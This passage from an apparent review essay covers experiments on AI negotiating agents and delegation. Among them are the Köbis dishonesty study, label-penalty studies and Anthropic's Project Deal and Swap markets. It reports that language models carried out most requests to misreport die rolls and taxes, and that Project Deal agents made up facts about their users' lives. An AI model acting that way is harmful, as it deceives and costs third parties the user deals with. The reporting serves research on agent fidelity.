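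Practice may also have helped the later participants, who each played three games, while the baseline players had played two. Scores averaged 0.556 in the first game, 0.557 in the second and 0.611 in the third. The rise could be chance, but if it came from practice, it added about 0.02 to the average for each form of help. Comparing the forms of help with each other avoids these problems because the same groups used all three. In that comparison, scores were 0.078 higher with the Delegate than with the Advisor.

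These figures measure the effect of having access to the Delegate, whether or not a player used it. To estimate the effect of using it, Zhu and colleagues started from each player's score, the player's gain divided by the group's best achievable surplus. The three players' scores add up to the group's score, so baseline players averaged 0.537/3 = 0.179. Access to the Delegate raised this by 0.084/3 = 0.028.

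About 64.6% of players with access used the Delegate, so the average gain for those who used it is 0.028/0.646 = 0.043. This estimate holds only if one player's Delegate doesn't change what the others earn, which is doubtful in a bargaining game.

### Did people who didn't delegate lose out?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the Delegate didn't enrich its users by taking advantage of people who bargained for themselves. In games with the Delegate, players who never used it for a proposal averaged 0.218 and those who did averaged 0.201, both above the baseline of 0.179.

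However, players chose whether to use the Delegate, so those who declined may have been better traders to begin with. The same averages fit two very different explanations:

| Explanation | Users without → with the Delegate | Non-users without → with others' Delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users benefited from other players' Delegates | 0.179 → 0.201 | 0.179 → 0.218 |
| Non-users were simply better traders | 0.158 → 0.201 | 0.218 → 0.218 |

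In both rows, the overall average rises from 0.179 to 0.207. If the first explanation is right, people who delegated gained 0.022, about half the adjusted estimate of 0.043, and non-users gained 0.039. If the second is right, people who delegated gained 0.043 and non-users gained nothing. A mixture of the two explanations would also fit.

Games with the Advisor offer some evidence that non-users were better traders. Those games also included 158 valuable trades that the AI had suggested, but players who didn't use the Advisor averaged 0.162, slightly below the baseline. If good AI proposals helped everyone who received them, these players should have gained too. Zhu and colleagues conclude that self-selection explains at least part of the non-users' high scores.

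There is also some evidence that non-users benefited. Players who accepted an offer from a Delegate tended to gain more than players who accepted an offer a person wrote without help. The people whose Delegates made those offers gained slightly less per trade on average, perhaps because the Delegate conceded something to get a larger deal accepted. Such a concession would benefit the other player, and it could still serve the user if the other player would otherwise have refused.

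There is no sign that non-users did worse than they would have in a game without AI, but their advantage over that baseline was not statistically significant (p = 0.054, or 0.16 after correction). The averages also don't show how evenly individual trades divided the gains, or whether one player in a group did badly while another did very well. Randomly requiring some players to delegate would remove self-selection.

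The game also protects people who bargain for themselves. The software shows players how an offer would change the total value of their chips, so they can easily refuse a losing trade. Buyers of used cars or insurance rarely get such a clear warning. Players also didn't know which offers came from an AI, and this may have helped too, since people may accept fewer offers from a player they know is an AI.

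### What people did with the AI's proposals

When Zhu and colleagues asked participants which form of help they would choose for another game, 44% chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate, 15% the Coach and 21% no AI. One person who preferred the Advisor liked it because "I still have full control." The researchers had deliberately not told participants how well the AI played, so some of this reluctance may have been sensible caution about an unfamiliar system.

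Participants used the Advisor for 55% of their proposals, the Delegate for 49% and the Coach for 43%. Those who asked the Advisor for a proposal sent it unchanged 71% of the time. Of their changes, 49% made the trade smaller and 37% made it larger. On average, the changes reduced trades of around 12 chips by about half a chip.

People paid even less attention to the Coach. Only about 31% changed their proposal after reading its comments, and people kept their original decision on whether to accept an offer 96% of the time. Time pressure may explain part of this, since drafting a proposal, waiting for comments and revising it took 35 to 40 seconds of each 60-second turn.

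Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to what they call a "human filter." In their view, the AI's proposals were equally good in all three forms, but people using the Advisor or the Coach weakened or ignored the proposals before other players saw them.

Based on the study's numbers, editing seems to explain only a small part of the gap between the Advisor and the Delegate. Unchanged AI proposals made up about 39% of all proposals in games with the Advisor (0.549 × 0.706) and 49% in games with the Delegate. If the benefit depended only on how many of these proposals reached the other players, the Advisor should have produced about 80% of the Delegate's gain, or 0.067, but it produced 0.006.

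Games with the Delegate also had more completed trades, and these were worth more on average. There were 352 trades with an average joint surplus of $3.20, compared with 324 trades averaging $2.94 in games with the Advisor. About half of the difference in total surplus therefore came from the number of trades and half from their value. People who used the Advisor accepted 40% of the offers they received, compared with 50% for non-users in the same games. Perhaps reading the AI's reasoning made them more demanding.

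Trades that people proposed by hand also created more value in games with the Delegate, averaging $3.11 compared with $2.68 in games with the Advisor. If the AI proposed 158 of the 324 trades in the Advisor games and people proposed the rest by hand, the AI's trades must have averaged about $3.21, even after users had edited some of them. That matches the average for all trades in games with the Delegate, so the edits can't have reduced the value of completed trades by much. They may have done more harm by preventing trades, or people may have played better by hand in games with the Delegate. Chance could also explain part of the gap.

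### Were the edits mistakes or preferences?

The edits bear on how well the AI represented its users. People may have given up money through caution or misplaced confidence in their own judgment, or they may have wanted something besides money, such as an even trade, that the AI's instructions left out. Zhu and colleagues support both readings. They describe the edits as weakening valuable proposals, but they also call even trades a form of "relational labor" that builds trust between people.

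The game's payment rule supports the case for lost efficiency, because participants earned more only by increasing the value of their chips, and they were playing with anonymous strangers in a single session. The AI's proposals involved about 12 or 13 chips, compared with about 10 in handwritten ones, and a larger trade creates more value when both players gain from each swap. Ana and Ben gain $9 together by swapping all ten chips but only $3.60 by swapping four, so a cautious edit can cost the other player money too. When participants explained which form of help they preferred, they mainly mentioned performance, control and convenience rather than fairness.

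One reason to think the preference is real is that the AI's instructions made maximizing its user's surplus its "sole directive." A user might rather lose 50 cents than propose a trade that seems lopsided. If she changed the Advisor's proposal for that reason, she would get what she wanted, but the experiment would count this as a loss. A Delegate that sent the original proposal would score higher, even though it represented her less faithfully.

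People in the earlier study seemed to care about even trades. They proposed them to anonymous strangers, with almost no reputation at stake, and 56 survey responses described collaborative strategies, compared with 112 about maximising profit. One participant wrote, "I aimed to be fair and reasonable with my trades." But players may also offer even trades for the sake of their own earnings, because they expect others to refuse anything worse. Trading evenly is also an easy rule to follow. Participants reported about the same mental effort with four colours as with two, as might be expected if many of them used a simple rule in both cases.

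The edits provide little evidence of a preference for fairness. The main pattern Zhu and colleagues report is that people made trades smaller, but a smaller trade isn't necessarily more even. Swapping four chips for four is no more even than swapping ten for ten. More than a third of the edits made the trade larger. Caution, or a wish to keep chips for later turns, explains the smaller trades at least as well as fairness does.

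Researchers could separate these motives by showing users how much each player would gain from a proposed trade. Someone who cares about equal gains might change Ana's 4-for-4 swap to 5-for-4, which is less even in chips but more even in dollars. Someone who still insisted on equal numbers of chips would more likely be following a habit or a rule of thumb. This would have to be a separate experiment, because revealing players' values would change how they bargain.

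Until someone runs such a test, a higher surplus alone doesn't show that the Delegate served people better than the Advisor did. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests personal agents in tasks such as refund disputes and medical-bill negotiations, makes a broader objection, similar to Liu's, that surplus and the number of deals closed don't measure whether an agent meets its duties to its user. The chip game gave the Delegate few opportunities to exceed its authority or reveal private information, but surplus also can't show whether the Delegate respected preferences that the game's score didn't include.

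### Keeping a veto

People are sometimes willing to accept an AI's proposals when they keep the final say. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. After they agreed on a deal, an AI interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised version, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted 87% of the time. Participants who went through this process were more satisfied with their final agreement than those who had no AI, and rated it as fairer.

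The AI in that experiment served both sides and rarely changed the price. It mostly added other terms, so people could accept its proposals without reopening the argument about who got how much. Participants also couldn't get a larger share by refusing, because they would only keep the deal they had already made. These conditions made the AI's proposals easier to accept than a bold trade from the Advisor.

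The AI also learned people's preferences after they had finished bargaining. Yang and Nyarko compare this with an older negotiation system that suggested improvements based on preferences people had entered beforehand and couldn't revise. In one study of that system, only 21 of the 163 pairs that reached an inefficient deal went on to improve it. Reopening the negotiation also took effort, so outdated preferences were probably only part of the reason.

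Zhu and colleagues propose a version of the Delegate that would act on its own unless the user vetoed a trade within a short period. Users could set a minimum gain, limit the size of a trade or forbid the agent from giving away a particular colour. They could also give it general guidance, such as to protect their relationship with another player. This would let users ask for even trades in advance, but those who felt obliged to check every trade would save little effort by delegating.

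## Experiments on how delegation changes what people ask for and accept

An agent that follows its orders exactly can still change how fair a deal is, because users may ask it to do things they wouldn't do in person, and the people it deals with may treat it worse than they would treat the user. In some experiments, people who instructed agents divided money more fairly than people who acted for themselves, but in others they cheated more.

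### Fairer terms when people decide in advance

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. Neither player gets anything if the second rejects it. People usually offer 40% to 50% of the money and usually reject offers of about 20%, although a player who cared only about money would accept anything above zero.

The main evidence that delegation makes people fairer predates today's language-model agents. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) had people play the game online, either directly or through a simple computer agent. People programmed the agent by filling in a form with the offer it should make, or with a yes or no for every offer it might receive. The agent followed the form exactly, so any difference in behaviour came from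 the users.

Each participant also played a variant called the impunity game, in which a player who rejects an offer gets nothing but the proposer still keeps the rest. Across both games, people who programmed an agent offered an average of 7.22 out of 20 lottery tickets, compared with 6.39 for people who played directly. If delegation made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Delegation had a stronger effect on responses, with people who programmed an agent accepting offers of only 2 or 3 tickets 39% of the time, compared with 62% for people who responded directly.

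The researchers count rejecting a lopsided offer as fair behaviour because it upholds a norm of equal shares, but rejection doesn't always make the outcome fairer. In the ultimatum game, it leaves both players with nothing, which is equal but wasteful. In the impunity game, it changes a division of 18 to 2 into 18 to 0.

Firmness also hurt users in a more realistic negotiation, in which 96 people sold mobile phones to a scripted buyer who conceded very little. Only 23% of sellers who used an agent reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly, and sellers without a deal got no lottery tickets. Sellers couldn't see what the deal was worth to the buyer, so this result may reflect tougher bargaining more than concern for fairness.

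de Melo and colleagues argue that people who program an agent have to consider every situation it might face, and that they fall back on general norms such as fairness to keep their answers consistent. To test this, they asked another group to fill in the same kind of form in advance but without any agent. This group accepted 46% of unfair offers, almost the same as the 45% for people with agents in that experiment and well below the 60% for people who responded directly. Deciding in advance therefore seems to matter more than having an agent. The explanation is less convincing for people making offers, who had to choose only one number either way.

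The same researchers found a similar effect in a 2019 study of self-driving cars. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). In the first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans in groups of four decided ten times whether to run the air conditioning after their car stopped. This was a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. People who programmed their car in advance turned the air conditioning off more often than people who decided in the moment. The U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* attributes this to selfish short-term rewards becoming less prominent when people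 plan ahead.

Later work supports these findings only in part. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied a game in which members of a group contribute to avert a shared risk. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people delegated to agents, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. In the 2025 Camry experiment, by contrast, agents split the gains evenly less often than people did. Users in that experiment wrote a general strategy and left the offers to a language model, whereas de Melo's participants chose the offers themselves.

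### Cheating through a vague goal

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied honesty instead of sharing. Their participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so participants earned 35 cents if they reported honestly and 60 if they reported all sixes. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reporting to a machine through one of three interfaces.

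| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Chose what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

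The first study had 597 participants. In the second, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. A vague goal lets people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it.

Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose the maximum-profit setting. Random choices would have produced about a sixth, so carelessness can't explain the result. The stakes were tiny, though, and people might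 hesitate more if a lie could earn them hundreds of dollars.

Instructing agents in ordinary language, as people usually do with today's personal agents, produced less cheating than the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, by their own account they asked for some cheating in about 25% of the instructions, close to the rate for the rule-based machine. They asked for about as much cheating from human agents as from AI agents. In a second task, participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They told AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically clear difference.

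These results complicate measuring preference fidelity. Nearly everyone was honest when reporting for themselves, but most people who used the dial asked for at least some cheating. An agent that obeyed the dial would do what its user requested but not what most people do on their own. A better-designed interface could change what users ask for without changing how well the agent follows instructions.

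### Requests that human agents refuse

Human and AI agents differed much more when they received dishonest instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, compared with 42% for human agents. In the tax task, the figures were 61% and 26%. The human agents could earn a bonus for following instructions, so many gave up money to stay honest.

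The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which usually complied in both tasks without a warning. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly banned misreporting. General reminders about honesty worked less well, which is a problem for developers who can't anticipate every kind of cheating. All four models are now old, and current ones may respond differently.

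An agent that carries out a dishonest request is faithful to its user in a narrow sense, but it harms other people. Suppose a homeowner wants to invent a rival bid. A human estate agent might refuse, which would protect the buyer. The buyer loses that protection if the homeowner uses an obedient AI agent instead, even though the homeowner is no less honest than before.

Competition between agents might make this worse. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose between agents after seeing each one's past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

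### Why delegation had opposite effects

The tasks differed in how precisely people had to state what they wanted. De Melo's participants entered exact offers or acceptance decisions, so they had to make any selfish choice themselves. People who turned a dial towards profit could leave that choice for the agent to work out, which probably explains much of the cheating with the dial.

Planning ahead can't fully explain these results, because it doesn't always make people follow social norms more closely. Participants using Köbis's rule-based interface specified a report for every possible die roll, much as de Melo's participants specified a response to every possible offer. Honesty still fell from 95% to 75%, which the researchers hadn't expected.

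The two tasks also differ in who loses money. A selfish offer in the ultimatum game leaves less for another player, and people have a familiar norm for dividing money with someone. A false die-roll report costs only the researchers. People who plan ahead may think more about fairness when they are deciding another player's share, and more about profit when there is no obvious victim.

The starting points also differed. With 95% of people honest in person, delegation could reduce honesty far more than it could improve it. People who played the ultimatum and impunity games directly offered only about a third of the tickets, which left plenty of room for fairer offers. Confusion about an unfamiliar form could also explain some of the decline in honesty with the rule-based machine, although participants did see an explanation of how it worked.

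A negotiating agent combines features of both tasks. Its user divides money with another person, as in the ultimatum game, but an instruction like "get me the best price" is as vague as setting a dial to profit. The results suggest users would bargain more fairly if the agent asked them for specific terms, such as the lowest share they think the other side should get. Researchers could test this by having some ultimatum-game players enter exact offers and others set a dial between fairness and profit.

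### How people bargain with an AI opponent

People may also offer less to an agent than to the person it represents. In a 2018 study by de Melo and colleagues, participants offered an average of 7.27 tickets to people and 6.34 to agents acting for people. They accepted unfair offers from the two at similar rates, 50% and 52%.

A recent laboratory experiment with a language model supports both findings. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka bargain over 100 points in each of ten rounds. One player made an opening offer, which the other could accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first player rejected the counteroffer, they made a final offer. If the second player rejected that, both got nothing.

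Delay reduced the value of both players' shares, especially the second player's. In a deal at the second stage, the first player's share kept 60% of its value and the second player's kept 40%. At the third stage, they kept 36% and 16%.

Under these rules, if both players cared only about points, the first player could open by offering just 16 of the 100 points, but almost everyone offered far more. The figure of 16 comes from working back from the final stage, where the first player could claim nearly all 100 points, worth 100 × 0.36 = 36 after the delay. To get agreement at the second stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. That would leave the second player with 40 × 0.4 = 16 points, so an opening offer of 16 would be enough.

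The researchers divided participants equally into three groups. The first group faced another person. The second faced GPT-5.4, whose points had no effect on anyone's pay. The third also faced GPT-5.4, but the model's points could determine another participant's pay.

| | Person | AI with no beneficiary | AI with a possible human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer people made | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
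| Even splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 that people rejected | 14.7% | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| Average payoff for people who moved first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average payoff for people who moved second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered another person. A possible human beneficiary didn't change that gap on average, but did make people much less likely to reject an unfair offer. Fu and colleagues suggest that rejecting an offer feels different when it might take money from someone. People making opening offers already had a strong bargaining position, and concern for the beneficiary may have been too weak to make them give it up.

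The evidence for the effect on rejections is weak. The 130 responses in each AI condition came from only 26 people, but the simplest statistical test treats them as independent. Participants also had to work out that someone might benefit from the agent's earnings, because the researchers told them only that their own pay might depend on what an AI agent earned. The beneficiary was a random participant who hadn't instructed the agent.

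Other evidence on rejections is also mixed. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. But in the last five rounds of the Osaka experiment, people became less willing to accept unfair offers from humans than from the AI.

The higher payoff for people who moved first against the AI may partly reflect how GPT-5.4 played. When it rejected an opening offer, it usually proposed to keep about 42 points, which would be worth only about 17 after the delay (42 × 0.4). In 40 of its 41 rejections, its counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it had refused. A user represented by this model would have lost points through the model's decisions as well as through other people's lower offers.

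### The cost of an AI label in a group

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three and saw a "Human" or "AI" label beside each opponent. Every player was in fact human, which removed differences in how people and agents play. Players could not see their own label, so those labeled "AI" had no reason to behave differently at the start.

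Each group of three players divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two could make a deal that left out the third, or all three could agree. The points lost value over two minutes, so everyone had a reason to settle quickly.

In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labeled Human. The gap appeared from the first offers. When players labeled Human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.33 points to the Human opponent and 2.39 to the AI opponent. The gap didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

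Players with the AI label were part of 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players with the Human label. But exclusion accounted for only 29% of the pay gap. The other 71% came from the worse terms that AI-labeled players got in the deals they joined, and they earned less even when all three players agreed. Checking only that people with agents are included in deals would miss most of the disadvantage that Godazgar and colleagues found. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with the same bargaining structure, women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out.

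The researchers told half the participants that AI players were autonomous and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The pay gap was £0.160 in the first group and £0.148 in the second. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the data don't rule out a reduction of around £0.07, nearly half the gap.

Older research gives more reason to expect that a human beneficiary would help. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found that people cared substantially more about a machine's payoff when they knew it went to a person. The Osaka results support this for rejections but not for offers, and the group experiment provides little support. This may be because "delegated their decisions" describes who is playing without stressing who gets the money.

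### Who bears the loss

The person behind the AI label bears the loss, and the other players collect it. The average payoffs in different kinds of group show this clearly:

| Labels in the group | Each Human player | Each AI player | Total for three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Human | £0.805 | – | £2.42 |
| Two Human, one AI | £0.882 | £0.659 | £2.42 |
| One Human, two AI | £0.873 | £0.756 | £2.39 |
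| Three AI | – | £0.768 | £2.30 |

Compared with players in an all-Human group, a lone player with the AI label earned about £0.15 less, while the other two earned almost £0.08 more each. The group's total was the same.

The gap was nearly twice as large when most of the group had the Human label. If people react the same way to real agents, early users will face the largest disadvantage, and it will shrink as more people delegate.

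The 2018 results suggest that users of agents could also lose by giving more and receiving less. People who programmed agents offered 0.83 more tickets than people who played directly, and people offered agents 0.93 fewer tickets than they offered humans. Whether that is unfair depends on how the tickets would otherwise have been divided, since a more generous offer may correct a division that favoured the user.

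Delegation might still leave users better off overall if a skilled agent gains more than the AI label loses, but Godazgar and colleagues didn't test real agents. Their game also allowed no conversation, so players couldn't explain themselves or build trust. About 9% of participants said they had doubted that the players labeled as AI were really AI, which might have somewhat reduced the measured gap.

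### Disclosing that a negotiator is an AI

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes experiments by Dvorak and colleagues in which telling people that the other player was GPT reduced prosocial behaviour across the board. A user could avoid this penalty by hiding the agent, as the software did in the three-player chip game.

Hiding the agent protects its user by withholding information the other side may want. Someone might reasonably share less with an agent that never tires and records everything, or doubt that a friendly message reflects the user's feelings. A disclosure rule would protect these people, but it would leave users worse off unless attitudes to agents changed.

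People may also judge the same offer differently when they know an AI made it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people how appropriate it was for a language model to divide money or reject an offer on someone's behalf, compared with that person doing so directly. Godazgar and colleagues cite the work as evidence that people may find an AI's offers less appropriate even when it represents someone. If so, an agent known to be an AI might have to offer more than its user would to seem equally fair.

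An agent can reduce the penalty by acting fairly, at least when it can communicate. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play social dilemma games with selfish, cooperative or fair AI agents, after a chance to communicate. Only the fair agents got as much cooperation as human partners did. Unconditional generosity didn't work as well, so users have little reason to choose it for their agents as a way to win people over.

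de Melo and colleagues recommended in 2018 that agents emphasise the person they work for. The newer experiments suggest that a general statement such as "I represent a human" may not be enough. A reminder that a rejection would cost the user money might work better, because people in the Osaka experiment responded to a possible beneficiary when they decided whether to accept an offer, but not when they made one.

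## Anthropic's employee markets: unequal agents and short interviews

In the Chicago market and the chip game, agents that bargained with each other ran on the same model, but outside the laboratory some people will have better agents than others. Anthropic tested the effect of this difference in Project Deal, a market for its employees' belongings that it ran in December 2025 and described in April 2026. People with the weaker agent made fewer deals at worse prices, but rated their deals just as fair. A second market, Project Swap, followed in September 2026 and measured how much an agent learns about its user's tastes from a short chat.

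### Selling a snowboard by proxy

Anthropic recruited 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers shaped their agent's instructions. Each volunteer had $100 to spend, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

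The agents traded for a week on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software picked agents at random to take a turn, which an agent could use to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language. Users couldn't step in, and the agents never asked them to approve anything. Anthropic doesn't recommend this arrangement for real use.

In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to hand over the goods. When Anthropic asked whether they would pay for a service like this, 46% said yes.

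Nobody knows the true surplus because the belongings were real. Sellers stated a minimum price in the interview, but someone who says she needs at least $20 for a lamp might be happy to sell it for $10.

### Four copies of one market

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but participants didn't learn which of the four was real until they had answered a survey about all of them.

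Random assignment removes the self-selection that complicated the chip game's results, and the two mixed markets allow a closer comparison. Suppose Nadia has Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, with the same belongings, minimum prices and instructions in both. If her Haiku agent closes five deals and her Opus agent closes seven, the difference can't come from these. It could come from luck or from her trading partners' models, but those influences tend to cancel out over many people.

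| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Chance of a gap this large if the model made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |

Two extra deals is a large effect, since the average participant in the real market took part in about 5.4 (186 deals × 2 people / 69 participants). The price effects are also large for such cheap goods, because $2.45 is about a fifth of the $12 median price. A few expensive items pulled the mean price up to $20.05.

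The price estimates compare sales of the same item in different markets, using 161 items that sold at least twice. The same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. Haiku had asked for $40 and let the buyer bargain the price down, while Opus had asked for $60 and then attracted several bidders. Some of Opus's advantage therefore came from the opening price and from finding more than one buyer.

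This points to a weakness that Anthropic acknowledges in the price estimates. The company assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own deals. If Opus was better at finding people who badly wanted an item, the $2.68 partly measures search rather than haggling, though the seller benefits either way.

When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated buyer effect of $2.45, so much of it probably reflects differences in the goods sold. Anthropic notes that earlier research on simulated purchases also found that stronger models get better prices.

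### If everyone had the better agent

Upgrading everyone's agent from Haiku to Opus would probably change prices very little. The upgrade raises the price by $2.68 on the seller's side and lowers it by $2.45 on the buyer's side, a net increase of about 23 cents if the two effects simply add up.

Opus doesn't seem to have increased the number of deals much either. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186, and the other three averaged about 199. One of those three was also all-Opus, and a difference of 13 deals could easily be luck. Still, if Opus created many deals that Haiku agents would have missed, the real market should have had more deals than average. The two extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed markets may have come largely at the expense of Haiku users, who were competing for the same goods and buyers.

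Much of the value of a better agent may therefore depend on other people not having one, which makes the gap between models more a question of fairness than of efficiency. If a company gave all its users the same mediocre agent, they could make about as many deals, at about the same prices, as if they all had an excellent one. If it sold the excellent agent to only half of them, money would move from the other half to the buyers.

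### Did people notice the difference?

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with their Opus deals, by about 0.2 on a seven-point scale, but a difference that size would arise by chance 38% of the time.

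Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings are consistent with this but don't measure it directly, because someone can think $14 is a fair price for a lamp and still have missed a chance to get it for $12.

Participants were also asked in the survey to rank the four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. This is a better test, because 28 of those who answered had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Seventeen of them ranked their Opus results higher, and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

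The 17 to 11 split proves very little. If the model made no difference and each of the 28 people decided by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would come up about 34% of the time. Only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The survey was also too small to show that people can't tell the difference. The 17–11 split is compatible with between about 41% and 79% of people preferring what Opus got them. Even if the true figure were 70%, a survey of 28 people would fail to detect the preference about half the time.

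The 11 people who preferred their Haiku results were not necessarily mistaken, because the sets contained different items as well as different prices. Saving $2.50 on each of five or six deals comes to about $14. A participant could give that up and still be better off by her own standards if her Haiku agent found the one armchair she wanted.

The survey made the disadvantage easier to spot than usual, because participants could see side by side that the same bike had sold for $38 in one market and $65 in another. If people have trouble noticing a weak agent even with that comparison, they are unlikely to notice it when they see only one price.

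### The second snowboard

When one participant collected his goods, he found that his agent had bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic's researchers were impressed that the agent had identified his taste so accurately from a short interview, but they thought he probably wouldn't have bought a second one himself.

The agent correctly identified what he liked but misjudged what he needed, because it had no information that he already owned a snowboard. The value of a snowboard depends on whether the buyer already has one. A test in which he and his agent only ranked a snowboard against a tent and a bicycle could have missed the error.

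Agents also made up facts about their users' lives. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologised for a slow reply and falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place, where it had a "conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online and had lost track of its role as an agent. This did no harm, but a similar invention about a bike's condition or a rival offer would mislead the other side without the user knowing.

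The agents were good at following explicit requests. One employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in every listing. Another, Mark, said he wanted his coworkers to think of him as "nice and not a haggler" and hoped to help people explore hobbies, so an agent that sold his things cheaply might have represented him perfectly.

### Ten books and a five-minute chat

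Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) added a direct measure of how well agents understood their users, which Project Deal had lacked. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to negotiate trades. The goal was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article for the Swedish news site Realtid, reports 201 participants.

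Each employee also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's. On average, the two rankings put 61% of book pairs in the same order. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

Ten books make 45 pairs. An agent that ranked the books at random would order 22.5 of these pairs the same way as its user on average, while the agents in Project Swap matched about 27.5. Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For these agents it is 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect match.

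The agent's most important task for the user is choosing the right book to pursue. If the 61% applied equally to every pair, the user would prefer an average of 0.39 × 9 = 3.5 of the other nine books to the agent's favourite. That favourite would have an average rank of 4.5 on the user's own list, compared with 5.5 for a book picked at random. The agents probably did a little better with their favourites, since a book someone would love is easier to tell from one they would hate than from one they would merely like.

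Comparing the agents with guessing may make them look better than they are, since ranking the books by general popularity could also beat 50%. But people might not rank unfamiliar books the same way twice, so a perfect score may be impossible.

A longer interview would probably help. Park and colleagues interviewed people for two hours to build their survey agents. That much time is hard to justify for buying a paperback but might be reasonable for buying a house, where a mistake would do more harm.

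### Trading well for the wrong things

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the participants. In Shahidi and colleagues' terms, eliciting users' preferences was a bigger problem than honouring them.

A simple calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose Lena's agent swaps a history of Rome for Omar's detective novel, and each agent is confident that its user will prefer the new book. If each has a 61% chance of being right, independently of the other, the possible results are:

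| Result of the swap | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both users prefer their new book | 0.61 × 0.61 = 37% |
| One prefers the new book, the other preferred the old one | 2 × 0.61 × 0.39 = 48% |
| Both preferred their old book | 0.39 × 0.39 = 15% |

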